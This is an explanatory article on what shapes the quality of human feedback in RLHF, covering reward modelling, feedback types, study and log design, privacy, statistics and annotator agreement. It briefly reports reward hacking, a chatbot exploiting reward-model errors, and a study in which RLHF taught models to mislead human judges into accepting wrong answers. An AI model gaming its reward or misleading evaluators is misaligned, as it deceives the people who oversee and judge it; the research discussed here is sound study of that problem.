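# What affects the quality of human feedback in reinforcement learning, and how to measure it from experiment logs

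## How human judgements train a reward model, and what good feedback means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that gives each piece of behaviour a score. The system being trained, called the agent, adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. A programmer can write such a rule for a thermostat or a video game, but writing one for a helpful answer or a good backflip is far harder, even though most people recognise either when they see it. RLHF therefore has people, called annotators, judge samples of the agent's behaviour. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and the agent trains with those predictions as its reward.

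The technique was developed in research on games and simulated robots and became famous with ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as one of several stages that now turn a raw language model into a usable product. Other stages train the model on example answers and on problems whose answers a program can check. AI models also produce some of the feedback. According to Lambert, academic studies find that their comparisons work about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

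Annotators' answers are usually the reward model's only evidence about the task, so their mistakes become part of the agent's training objective. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) lists six factors that affect how many mistakes annotators make, including the type of feedback and the annotator's knowledge.

### From a judgement to a trained system

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set the pattern with Atari games and simulated robots. Their system runs three processes side by side:

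1. The policy, the neural network that chooses the agent's actions, acts in the simulation and updates itself to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the recordings and shows them to an annotator, who picks the better one, calls them equal, or says that they cannot be compared.
3. The reward model adjusts its parameters to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

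Contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well as they did when the same learning algorithm used the true reward. The researchers also taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips, for which they had no reward function. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time.

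The three processes have to run together. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on indefinitely.

To build a chatbot, the developer first trains a language model on example answers until it can respond to questions. Annotators then compare answers to the same prompt. The reward model, typically another language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, learns to score the preferred answers higher. The chatbot then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates people's judgement and a chatbot optimized too hard for its score ends up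 exploiting its errors. (Textbooks often write the strength of this penalty as β, which is unrelated to the β below.) Some newer methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the same human comparisons.

### Types of feedback

Comparisons are the most common kind of feedback, but people can teach a system in other ways. The last column of the table follows *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), in which Metz, Geiszl and colleagues trained reward models for simulated robots and vehicles on each type of feedback.

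| Type | Chatbot example | Simulated-robot example | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | An annotator gives an answer 4 out of 5 | An annotator gives a clip of a walking robot 7 out of 10 | To predict the number itself |
| Comparison | An annotator picks the better of two answers | An annotator picks the clip in which Hopper lands upright | To score the chosen option higher |
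| Correction | An annotator rewrites a false sentence | An annotator replaces a stumble with a better sequence of movements | To score the corrected version above the original |
| Demonstration | An annotator writes a model answer from scratch | An annotator steers a robot arm through the task | To score the demonstration above random behaviour |
| Description of features | An annotator states that medical answers should mention side effects | An annotator marks "torso close to the ground" as bad | To attach a value to the feature wherever it occurs |

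Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that one formula can cover these very different kinds of data if we treat every act of feedback as a choice from a set of options. In a comparison, the set has two options and the annotator sees both. In a demonstration, it contains every behaviour the person could have shown. Even switching a robot off is a choice, since the person could have let it carry on. Outside comparisons, the researcher often has to guess what the options were, and a wrong guess leads to wrong conclusions about the reward.

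Christiano and colleagues used comparisons for a more practical reason. They found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. In the 2025 experiments by Metz and colleagues, other types of feedback often worked as well as comparisons or better. But a program generated all of that feedback from the known reward, so the experiments tested how much a reward model can learn from each type, without testing how reliably people give it.

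### The Bradley-Terry model

A reward model outputs scores, whereas annotators make choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the two. It gives each option a positive strength and sets the probability of choosing A over B at A's share of the combined strength. If the strength of an option with reward r is exp(βr), the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

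The probability of choosing A depends only on the difference between the two options' rewards. It is one half when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as A's reward increases relative to the other's.

The rationality coefficient β measures how closely an annotator's choices follow the reward. At β = 0, the annotator picks either option with equal probability, whatever their rewards. If option A is better by one unit of reward, the annotator picks it about 73% of the time at β = 1 and about 99% of the time at β = 5. As β approaches infinity, the probability of picking the better option approaches 100%, however small the difference in reward. The term "rationality" is too broad, though, because β only measures how closely choices follow one particular reward function. An annotator who always picks the longer answer has a very high β if the reward is length, but perhaps a β near zero if the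 reward is correctness.

β also has no meaning apart from the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability as it was. Researchers who train language models therefore usually fix β at 1 and let the reward model find its own scale. A study that wants to compare β between people needs a common scale, for instance a game's own points.

To fit the reward model, one asks how probable the annotators' actual choices are under its current scores. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability:

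loss = −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(−β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

Training lowers the average of this loss over all comparisons. The loss is about 0.11 if the reward model gave the annotator's choice a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. The loss is therefore largest when the reward model confidently disagrees with the annotator, which helps correct the model when it is wrong but causes problems when the annotator is wrong. For example, if someone clicks the wrong button on an obvious pair whose scores differ by ten units, and β is 1, the loss is about 10, and training pushes the reward model strongly towards the mistaken choice.

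Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, whatever the pair. The predicted probability that an annotator picks the better option then never exceeds 95%, and the same mistake adds about 3 to the loss. They reasoned that people make some errors at a constant rate, even on easy questions, while the plain formula lets the error rate fall to zero as the gap in reward widens. They counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and left out the pairs that annotators could not compare.

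### Four meanings of "quality"

Researchers who call feedback "good" may have any of four things in mind:

- **Agreement:** different annotators give the same answer to the same question.
- **Self-consistency:** one annotator gives the same answer when the question, or an equivalent one, comes round again.
- **Accuracy:** the answers match a ground-truth reward, a score that the experimenter knows independently.
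- **Usefulness for training:** an agent trained on the feedback ends up behaving well.

Feedback can be consistent and predictable without measuring the quality the developer intended. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that an annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative", when the developer meant something broader, can still answer repeated questions very reliably. The annotator's preferences are real, but they concern a different quality from the one the developer had in mind, and no consistency check will reveal this. The reward model will readily learn the pattern and may predict this annotator's future choices very well.

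Screening annotators for consistency can greatly change what a system learns. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Consistency alone is not enough to establish that the new verdicts are better.

Agreement between annotators is similarly unreliable when they share a weakness, because people who are all convinced by the same false argument will agree with one another. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowdworkers were less likely to find errors in answers with an assertive tone. This evidence is suggestive at most, since assertive answers may contain somewhat fewer errors. The experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provide stronger evidence because the researchers knew which answers were correct. After RLHF on a question-answering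 task, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers, up from 42.9%, and the share of wrong answers that they accepted as right rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

Feedback that departs from the true reward can also train a better agent than feedback that matches it exactly. On a task with Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, Christiano and colleagues trained one agent on human comparisons and others on comparisons that a program computed without error from the true reward. The agent trained on human comparisons performed clearly better, apparently because the annotators had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which gave the agent a helpful intermediate goal. There was only one run with human feedback, so the size of the advantage means little.

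*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such cases. It defines a reward model's accuracy as the share of pairs of outputs that the model ranks in the same order as the ground truth. A model can rank every pair correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the answers that a chatbot is likely to produce, which leaves the training algorithm with almost no difference in score to learn from. The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of those scores raised to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a very inaccurate one. The proof of that comparison assumes a simplified policy and exact gradients, but experiments on language models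 of up to 8 billion parameters also support it.

In the 2025 robot experiments by Metz and colleagues, how closely a learned reward tracked the true one poorly predicted how well the agent performed. The match was close in the Ant environment, where the agent was mediocre, and looser in Humanoid, where some agents came near expert level. Moderate noise in the feedback sometimes helped.

### Seven criteria and where to measure them

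The four meanings above leave out the annotator's side, such as whether the questions are exhausting or whether the buttons let people say what they think. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and condenses the many terms in use into seven criteria. It groups the criteria by whether they concern how good the experience is for the human, how well the interface can collect and process the feedback, or how well a model can learn from it. The last column of the table shows where a researcher would find the measurements the paper proposes.

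| Criterion | Viewpoint | What it asks | Log or questionnaire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Human | Can annotators convey what they mean? | Questionnaire; the log offers hints, such as which feedback type people choose |
| Ease | Human | How much time and mental effort does an answer take? | Log for time, questionnaire for effort |
| Definiteness | Interface | Is the uncertainty of each answer known? | Log, if the interface lets annotators state their confidence |
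| Context independence | Interface | Would the answer hold in other circumstances? | Log for circumstances that the study recorded or varied, questionnaire for personal background |
| Precision | Model | Does the same question get the same answer again? | Log, if it contains repeated items |
| Unbiasedness | Model | Do the errors lean in one direction? | Log plus reference answers |
| Informativeness | Model | How much does the answer teach the reward model? | Log plus the reward model itself |

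The framework is a way of sorting the literature and includes no experiment on which criterion matters most. The criteria can also conflict. For example, a demonstration may be highly expressive, but it takes far more effort than a click, and two demonstrations of the same task rarely match.

Most entries in the last column carry a condition that a researcher has to meet before the study starts. For example, a researcher cannot compute precision from a log in which each question appears only once. Unbiasedness is even harder to measure. Metz and colleagues note that bias is difficult to estimate when human feedback is the only source of reward, and they suggest using a reference set with known answers. In a game, the points can supply those answers. For a poem or personal advice, there may be no true reward, and any reference set would itself be somebody's judgement.

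Precision corresponds roughly to self-consistency, unbiasedness to accuracy, and informativeness to usefulness for training. The framework does not list agreement between people separately. In the framework, annotators are separate sources whose answers may really differ, and pooling them adds variance. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that if two annotators hold different values, a system might reasonably adapt to each of them, but if they have merely understood "helpful" differently, the developer should rewrite the question.

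## Designing the study and its log

Before collecting feedback, a researcher has to decide which influences on its quality to vary, which to hold constant and which only to record. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz et al.) lists six factors that are a useful starting point: feedback type, task, training progress, personality, knowledge and cognitive demand.

### Which factors a researcher can assign

Metz and colleagues think that experiments with human subjects can directly separate the effects of feedback type, task and training progress. They consider personality, knowledge and cognitive demand only partly measurable, because researchers cannot fully separate them from the other factors. They don't explain why, but much of the difference is that researchers can randomly assign the first three factors but not a participant's personality or knowledge.

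Researchers can randomly assign whether someone rates clips or compares them, which game the clips come from, and whether an early or a late version of the agent produced them. They can't randomly assign personality traits such as patience. Patient annotators may also differ from others in age, first language, years of playing video games, and reasons for doing paid annotation. If they turn out to be more accurate, any of these differences might be the reason.

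Knowledge is slightly easier to vary, since one can teach the rules of a game to a random half of the annotators, but a short lesson cannot provide expertise like a radiologist's. Longer clips or tighter deadlines raise cognitive demand, but they also change the task. Demand also depends on knowledge, because a chess position that exhausts a beginner may need only a glance from a master. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which deals with robots that work alongside people, describes time per query and cognitive load as measures of effort.

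Researchers can separate the effects of feedback type, task and training progress only if they plan the study to do so. In ordinary training, the agent improves while the annotator grows more practised and more tired, so a change in feedback quality between the first hour and the third could come from either the agent or the annotator. For commercial data collection, Lambert describes a typical contract as a six-week series of weekly batches, with the first weeks used for calibration. The chatbot, the instructions and the annotators' experience can all differ from one batch to the next. To isolate the effect of training progress, researchers can save outputs from several stages of training and show them to each annotator in random order.

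### Confounding and its remedies

Good management can easily produce confounding. Suppose a project manager sends most of the hard items to experts and most of the easy ones to novices, 100 items to each group. The numbers here are invented:

| | Easy items correct | Hard items correct | All items correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 19 of 20 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 83% |
| Novices | 72 of 80 (90%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 85% |

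The experts do better on easy items and much better on hard ones, yet the novices have the higher total. A researcher who knows which items were hard can compare the groups within each column and correctly conclude that the experts are better. If the manager had sent every hard item to the experts and every easy one to the novices, no analysis could have separated the effect of expertise from that of difficulty.

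Random assignment prevents this. The software draws the items for each annotator by lot, so experts and novices face equally hard ones on average. It should also draw lots for who uses which interface, which balances the groups even on characteristics that nobody thought to record. (Expertise itself stays unassigned, so a gap between experts and novices may still reflect other differences between the two groups.)

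If every annotator uses both interfaces, each person's results can be compared with their own, but people are more practised, and perhaps more bored, by the time they reach the second interface. Counterbalancing deals with this by having half the people start with each. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a study of two ways for people to correct a robot, each of the 14 participants tried both methods in counterbalanced order but worked on only one of two tasks. This design compares the methods far better than the tasks, since only about seven people would have done each task if the split was even. Counterbalancing also assumes that the carry-over is about the same in both directions. If people learn a trick from interface A that they go on using in B, but learn nothing from B, only the first half of each session gives a comparison free of carry-over.

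Some items should be shared, meaning that every annotator answers them. Without this overlap, it is hard to tell whether a low score comes from a careless annotator or a difficult batch. Some should be repeated items, which the same annotator sees again later, ideally with the options' positions swapped, to test self-consistency. Some should be calibration items, which have known answers.

Calibration items have to look like all the others, or people will take special care over them. They also have to vary in difficulty, because items that everyone gets right can't show a difference between two interfaces. In a game, researchers can easily vary the difficulty by choosing some pairs of clips with nearly equal scores and some with very different ones. Metz and colleagues suggest spreading calibration through the whole session, because a single block at the start may miss influences that appear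 later.

### How RLHF-Blender works

RLHF-Blender is open-source software for running such studies with agents in simulated environments. An answer passes through it in five steps:

1. A sampler picks one or more recorded episodes of the agent's behaviour and sends them to the interface.
2. The annotator responds. There is a slider for ratings, a drag-and-drop list for rankings, a brush for highlighting important parts of the image, and a control for picking a moment in a recording and suggesting a better action. Researchers can switch each of these on or off. To reproduce the classic set-up by Christiano and colleagues, they would leave only the ranking list and limit it to two episodes.
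3. A translator converts the response into a standard format and links it to the behaviour it concerns.
4. A reward model trains on the translated responses, with a loss that suits the type of feedback, such as squared error for ratings.
5. The software logs each anonymous user's data in separate files or tables.

The agent can learn live while people give feedback, but Metz and colleagues prefer recordings made in advance because live training needs careful synchronisation. Recordings also let a researcher choose which stage of training an annotator sees.

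The sampler has four modes. Random sampling ignores the quality of the episodes. Progressive sampling shows newer or more skilled behaviour as the session goes on, which imitates an agent in training. Query-based sampling selects the most useful queries, such as episodes on which the reward model has a high loss. The state-machine mode switches between the other three, or between sources of data, at set points. For example, it could interrupt the ordinary clips with a block of calibration items every ten minutes.

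The sampling mode affects which conclusions the data can support. Query-based sampling may train a reward model with fewer answers, but it chooses each new item based on earlier answers. If each annotator has a separate reward model, two annotators soon see different items, possibly of different difficulty, which causes the same confounding as in the expert example. Progressive sampling confounds the agent's skill with the time the annotator has already spent working. Random sampling is the safest choice for comparing people or interfaces, at least for a fixed portion of the items.

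The interface can also include a panel that shows annotators an estimate of how good their feedback is. This might keep them motivated, but it could also change the behaviour the study is trying to measure, so a researcher should either leave the panel off or show it to a random half of the annotators.

### The encoding grammar

The translator's format has to hold a click, a rewritten move and a brushstroke alike. Metz and colleagues define it as a small grammar, shown here with most abbreviations written out. A vertical bar means "or":

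```
Feedback     →  one Target or several, Level, Information, Metadata
Target       →  Episode | State | Segment | All
Level        →  Instance | Feature
Information  →  Evaluate | Instruct | Describe | None
Evaluate     →  score
Instruct     →  Policy | Action
Describe     →  Mask | State, Annotation
Metadata     →  Timestamp, User-ID, ...
```

The target is the behaviour the feedback concerns, which can be a whole episode, a segment of it, a single moment (a state), or everything at once. The level is whether the feedback judges particular behaviour or a general feature. The information is the content of the feedback. "None" covers signals people give off unintentionally, such as where they look.

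If someone prefers segment 12 to segment 47, the record has two targets, the level "Instance", and an evaluation that ranks segment 12 first and segment 47 second. If someone pauses a recording and says that the agent should have turned left, the target is one state and the information is an instruction with the action "left". If someone brushes over a key in the image to mark it as important, the level is "Feature" and the information is a description with a mask over that area.

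If all feedback is stored in one format, the same analysis script can read every study. But the format omits some distinctions. For example, it stores a human demonstration as a target like any other, although Metz and colleagues point out that a demonstration does not come from the agent's policy and needs different treatment. A researcher would have to flag it in the metadata. The format leaves the list of metadata fields open, and the fields researchers add determine most of what they can later explain from the log.

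### What has become of RLHF-Blender

Metz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had not yet tested RLHF-Blender in a large user study. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, pointed out the same limitation and added that RLHF-Blender could not easily be extended to more environments. Their platform has a similar sampler and translator, and they used it to collect crowdsourced feedback on 30 tasks.

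RLHF-Blender has since gained environments. As of June 2026, its documentation listed Atari games, simulated robots and driving, among others, and researchers can register any environment that follows Gymnasium, a common programming standard. The software still looks unfinished in places. Its *Changelog* has a single entry, for pre-release 0.2.0. The *Getting Started* page explains how to run an experiment and export participants' actions as a spreadsheet file, but its "Train models" section contains only "Coming soon", even though the main page lists tools for training reward models.

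The group's later research has turned to simulated feedback. After their 2025 experiments with it, Metz and colleagues called for studies with people to find out how noisy each type of feedback is, and they describe real human feedback as a next step on the project's web page. Metz's list of publications, which runs to 2025, includes no user study carried out with RLHF-Blender. The system is a well-considered template for an experiment, but the group has yet to show how well it works with a large number of annotators.

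### One complete log record

Below is an invented record of an annotator in a chatbot study comparing two answers to the same prompt. It includes more metadata than is listed in RLHF-Blender's grammar.

| Field | Value | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator ID | P017 | Does this person answer differently from others? |
| Session ID | P017-3 | Do the person's answers change between sittings? |
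| Item ID | Q0412, with stored copies of the prompt and both answers | Did others, or the same person on another day, make the same choice? |
| Item role | Calibration; the second answer is correct | Was this choice right? |
| Screen position | Second answer on the left | Does the person favour one side? |
| Time shown | 14:03:07.2 | When could the person start reading? |
| Time answered | 14:03:31.8 | How long did the decision take? (Here 24.6 seconds) |
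| Response | "Left slightly better" | What did the person choose, and how strongly? |
| Edits | Chose right at 14:03:19.5, changed to left at 14:03:29.0 | Did the person hesitate or click by mistake? |
| Skips | None here; two earlier in the session | Does the person avoid certain items? |
| Interface version | B, build 1.4, instructions version 3 | Did a change in the design or wording alter the answers? |
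| Assignment | Interface drawn at random; this person's second | Is the comparison between interfaces fair? |
| Policy checkpoint | Training step 12,000 for both answers | Does feedback change as the chatbot improves? |
| Payment scheme | £12 an hour, no bonus | Does the pay reward speed? |
| Prior workload | 46 items and 38 minutes since the last break | Does quality fall as people tire? |

Several of these fields are easy to get wrong. The clock for "time shown" should start when both answers are visible on the annotator's own screen, because a slow connection would otherwise look like slow thinking. For video clips, the log also needs the time each clip finished playing. Skipped items should be recorded too. If the software saves only completed answers, the items that people found too hard or too unpleasant are lost, and the remaining data look cleaner than they should.

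The log should keep each annotator's judgment exactly as given. Lambert notes that some early work on language models collected preferences on an eight-point scale and then reduced these ratings to a plain choice for training. Researchers can make that reduction later, but they cannot recover the degree of preference if the log stored only the chosen answer. The log should also store both answers, because an annotator may choose a poor answer over a worse one, and the choice means little without the alternative.

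When annotators chat with the model, it also helps to log who wrote each prompt. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the same person should write a prompt and judge the replies, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them.

Prior workload is the least reliable field. The software can count items and breaks, but it can't record work done elsewhere, such as a morning spent labelling violent images for another company. A short question about other work at the start of each session helps a little.

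### What public datasets leave out

Most researchers work with published preference data instead of running their own studies, and these data contain only a fraction of this record. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), they typically include the prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one. They often include timestamps and sometimes annotator IDs. Time on task, breaks, workload and the material a person saw earlier are usually missing. In many cases the data also don't show who was sent which kind of task, which researchers would need to know to detect that a manager gave the hard items to the experts.

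Ghafouri and colleagues looked for datasets they could use to check whether people answer consistently. They report that the most widely used ones lack repeated items, reworded versions of the same item, or the necessary timing information. They chose PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same annotators happened to have rated very similar prompts, but their test of wording in PluriHarms used only seven pairs of prompts.

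The two papers differ somewhat on how common timestamps are, but this hardly matters for measuring decision times, because a single timestamp per answer does not show when the item appeared. The time between consecutive answers gives an upper limit on the decision time, since it includes any breaks the person took.

Companies probably hold better logs than they publish. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the collection methods. He adds that vendors' default contracts often forbid buyers to release the data.

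An analyst can partly make up for some gaps in the log. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose using timestamps to estimate session length, and the topics of preceding prompts to estimate a person's recent exposure to distressing material. Both estimates need an annotator ID to apply to individuals. Without one, even the ordinary margin of error is hard to calculate, as the example at the end of this section explains.

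### Privacy

A log this detailed also records a person's working day, down to the length of each pause. If a payment list links a code such as P017 to a name, the log stored under that code is not anonymous, and EU data protection law still treats it as personal data for anyone who holds the list.

The researcher should create new participant codes instead of reusing the IDs from a recruitment platform, store the list that links codes to people separately, and delete that list once payments and withdrawals are settled. The researcher should also read free-text comments before releasing them, because people mention their employers and illnesses. The published log can usually replace clock times with durations and session dates with session order, which preserves decision times and most of the information about fatigue.

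Background questions can reveal who an annotator is. A study of medical knowledge has to ask about medical training, but if only one annotator is a cardiologist aged 60 to 65 from a small country, those details nearly identify her. Broad categories reduce this risk but make the analysis less detailed. Annotators should also know before they start that the software records their timing and edits, and whether their employer will see the results. People who suspect that a log will affect their pay may work differently.

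### Exclusion rules

Some participants click through without reading, and most studies remove them. *DxHF* (2025), which compared two interfaces for judging chatbot answers, excluded people who took less than 10 seconds per response. *RLHS* (2025) removed people who finished a five-minute study in under 90 seconds, and those whose written explanations the researchers found unreasonable. *BlenDAgger* excluded one of its 15 recruits for having too much experience, because it studied non-experts.

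These rules are all defensible, but so are many others, and the choice can change the result, as it did when Ghafouri and colleagues screened annotators for consistency. Someone who picks a threshold after seeing the data can pick the one that favours the new interface, perhaps without noticing. Researchers should therefore write down and date the rule before data collection begins, and make it precise enough for a program to apply. Where a rule needs human judgement, as with written explanations, the judge should not know which interface the participant used.

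Excluding people for answering too quickly can bias a comparison of interfaces. If one design lets people answer well in eight seconds, a ten-second minimum removes some of its best users and keeps the slower ones, so the groups are no longer comparable even though the software assigned them at random. Researchers can more safely base exclusions on a practice round that everyone completes before seeing different interfaces. Otherwise, they can report the result with and without the excluded people.

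If a researcher removes everyone who scores below 60% on the calibration items and then reports the remaining people's accuracy on the same items, the reported figure will be too high. The researcher should measure their accuracy on a separate set of items.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose 40 people use interface A, another 40 use interface B, and each person answers 20 calibration items. With A they get 80% right, with B 70%. Each interface has 800 answers. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary if one repeated the study, would be

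√(0.8 × 0.2 / 800 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 800) = 0.0215

The observed difference of 0.10 is 4.65 times its standard error (z = 4.65). This is well above 1.96, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, so the evidence for interface A looks very strong.

But the 800 answers come from only 40 people. Someone who misunderstood the instructions will get many items wrong, and their twentieth answer adds little to what the first nineteen revealed. The within-person correlation ρ expresses how much more alike two answers from one person are than two answers from different people. A standard formula, the Kish design effect, turns it into a correction. For n answers per person,

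design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

With 20 answers per person and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The variance is 2.9 times as large as the simple calculation assumed, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2.9, to 0.0366, and z falls to 2.73. The 800 answers give about as much information as 276 independent ones. Interface A still does better, but the 95% confidence interval for its advantage is now about 3 to 17 percentage points instead of 6 to 14.

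The value ρ = 0.1 is an assumption. At ρ = 0.2, z would be 2.12, and at 0.3 it would be 1.80, which is no longer significant. A small pilot study with annotator IDs can give a rough estimate of ρ. Answers from different people who share a workplace can also be correlated. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same formula to teams of 200 annotators who each give one answer. With a correlation of 0.1 within each team, 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. They note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators, so their figure is also illustrative.

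Correlation within people also changes how best to spend a budget. The table keeps the 80% and 70% and the correlation of 0.1:

| People per interface | Items per person | Answers per interface | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 0.0366 | 2.73 |
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 0.0337 | 2.97 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 0.0296 | 3.37 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 0.0259 | 3.86 |

Doubling the number of calibration items barely helps. With 40 people per interface, z could not rise above 3.29 however many items they answered. Spreading the original 800 answers over twice as many people helps more, although each new person needs recruiting and training.

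Having everyone use both interfaces can reduce the standard error further. If 80 people answer ten items on each, and each person's skill relative to the others is the same on both, individual skill cancels out of the comparison and the standard error drops to about 0.020. This is the main advantage of designs like those of *DxHF* and *BlenDAgger*, provided that using one interface does not change how people use the other.

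A researcher should do this calculation before recruiting anyone. If the true difference is 10 points, the original design has a roughly 78% chance of producing a significant result. If the difference is 5 points, say 75% against 70%, the chance drops to about 25%, and raising that chance to 80% would take around 180 people per interface.

When a study judges an interface by the agent it helps to train, a person's entire session may yield just one trained agent, and therefore one data point. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts tried an interface for comparing many robot clips at once. The resulting agents had an average reward of 1043, against 648 with ordinary pairwise comparison, but this difference was not enough to establish statistical significance.

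The formula above also treats the 20 items as the only ones of interest. If both groups answer the same 20, differences in difficulty largely cancel out, but interface A might happen to suit those particular questions. Drawing each person's items at random from a pool of several hundred reduces this risk. A statistical model that accounts for variation among both people and items can then estimate how far the result is likely to hold for new questions.

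## Checking whether people agree with each other and with themselves

Researchers can measure agreement and self-consistency without right answers to compare against, so both are as easy to measure for poems as for video games. Measuring agreement requires different people to judge the same items, while measuring self-consistency requires the same person to judge an item more than once.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

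Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same answer. It flatters people who guess, since two annotators who flip coins will agree on about half of all comparisons. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less than that. Chance agreement depends on how often each person picks each option. Below are two invented pairs of annotators, both of whom agree on 76 of 100 comparisons:

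| | Each picks left 50 times | Each picks left 80 times |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick left | 38 | 68 |
| Both pick right | 38 | 8 |
| They differ | 24 | 24 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 |
| Kappa | 0.26 / 0.50 = 0.52 | 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25 |

How to interpret the lower kappa depends on why people picked left so often. If the software randomised the sides, the better option should be on the left about half the time, so these annotators share a habit of clicking left, which accounts for some of their agreement. If the software did not randomise the sides, the left option may have been better on most pairs. Two annotators who each judge 86% of pairs correctly, with independent mistakes, agree on about 76% of them. If the left option is better on 92 of the 100 pairs, they will also pick left about 80 times each and get a kappa of 0.25. Equally accurate annotators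 would get 0.52 on a set where each side is better half the time. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare unless annotators chose left and right about equally often in both.

Cohen's kappa handles two annotators. For larger groups, Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Fleiss' kappa if everyone answers every item and Krippendorff's alpha if they do not, which is the usual situation in a large project. Alpha starts from disagreement:

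α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the two pairs above, alpha is also 0.52 and 0.25. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains that alpha can be calculated with missing answers and on different kinds of scale. On a rating scale, a researcher can square the gaps, so that a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point one. Cohen's kappa has a weighted version that does the same. Kraus and Kroll advise against using raw agreement, but it is worth publishing next to kappa, along with how often people chose each option, so that readers can see why kappa is high or low.

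### Agreement in recent preference data

People agree only moderately about which chatbot answer is better. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people compared dialogues about dementia care, and in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), a small group compared answers from six models. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) released each person's judgments for two much larger datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, for which only the combined judgments had been public. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the highest agreement, for a dataset from NVIDIA.

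| Data | Answers per item | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia-care dialogues, 400 comparisons | 3 | Fleiss' kappa | 0.52 |
| Answers from six models, 120 comparisons | 5 | Alpha | 0.47 |
| MultiPref, about 10,000 comparisons | 4 | Weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2, about 12,000 comparisons, unfiltered | 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa | 0.39 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, about 40,000 comparisons, filtered | 3 kept out of 3 to 5 | Weighted kappa | 0.89 |

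Ties account for much of the disagreement in some studies. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, 63% of the disagreements were between someone who called a tie and someone who picked a side. When both people picked a side, the average kappa was 0.68. (The researchers had also left out a sixth annotator, who agreed less with the others than they did among themselves.)

The 0.89 warrants more caution because it was calculated after filtering. Annotators chose among six options, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each item, Wang and colleagues kept the three answers closest to one another, and they dropped the item if even those three were more than two points apart. They credit the high kappa partly to this filtering and partly to strict recruitment.

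The filter, which keeps the three closest of five answers, could alone have produced most of this agreement. If five people picked among the six options at random, at least three would always land on the same side of the scale, where no two options are more than two points apart. The filter would therefore always find three similar answers and never drop an item. The weighted kappa among the answers it kept would be above 0.8, the level that Wang and colleagues describe as strong reliability. Their annotators surely did far better than random, but we can't tell that from this kappa. For the earlier HelpSteer2 data, *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa for helpfulness ratings of 0.465 at first and 0.706 after the team had kept the three closest answers and reviewed the annotations.

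A researcher should calculate agreement before removing any data, which requires a log of every individual answer. Some newer datasets include many answers per item. For example, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset in which at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts.

### Four tests of self-consistency

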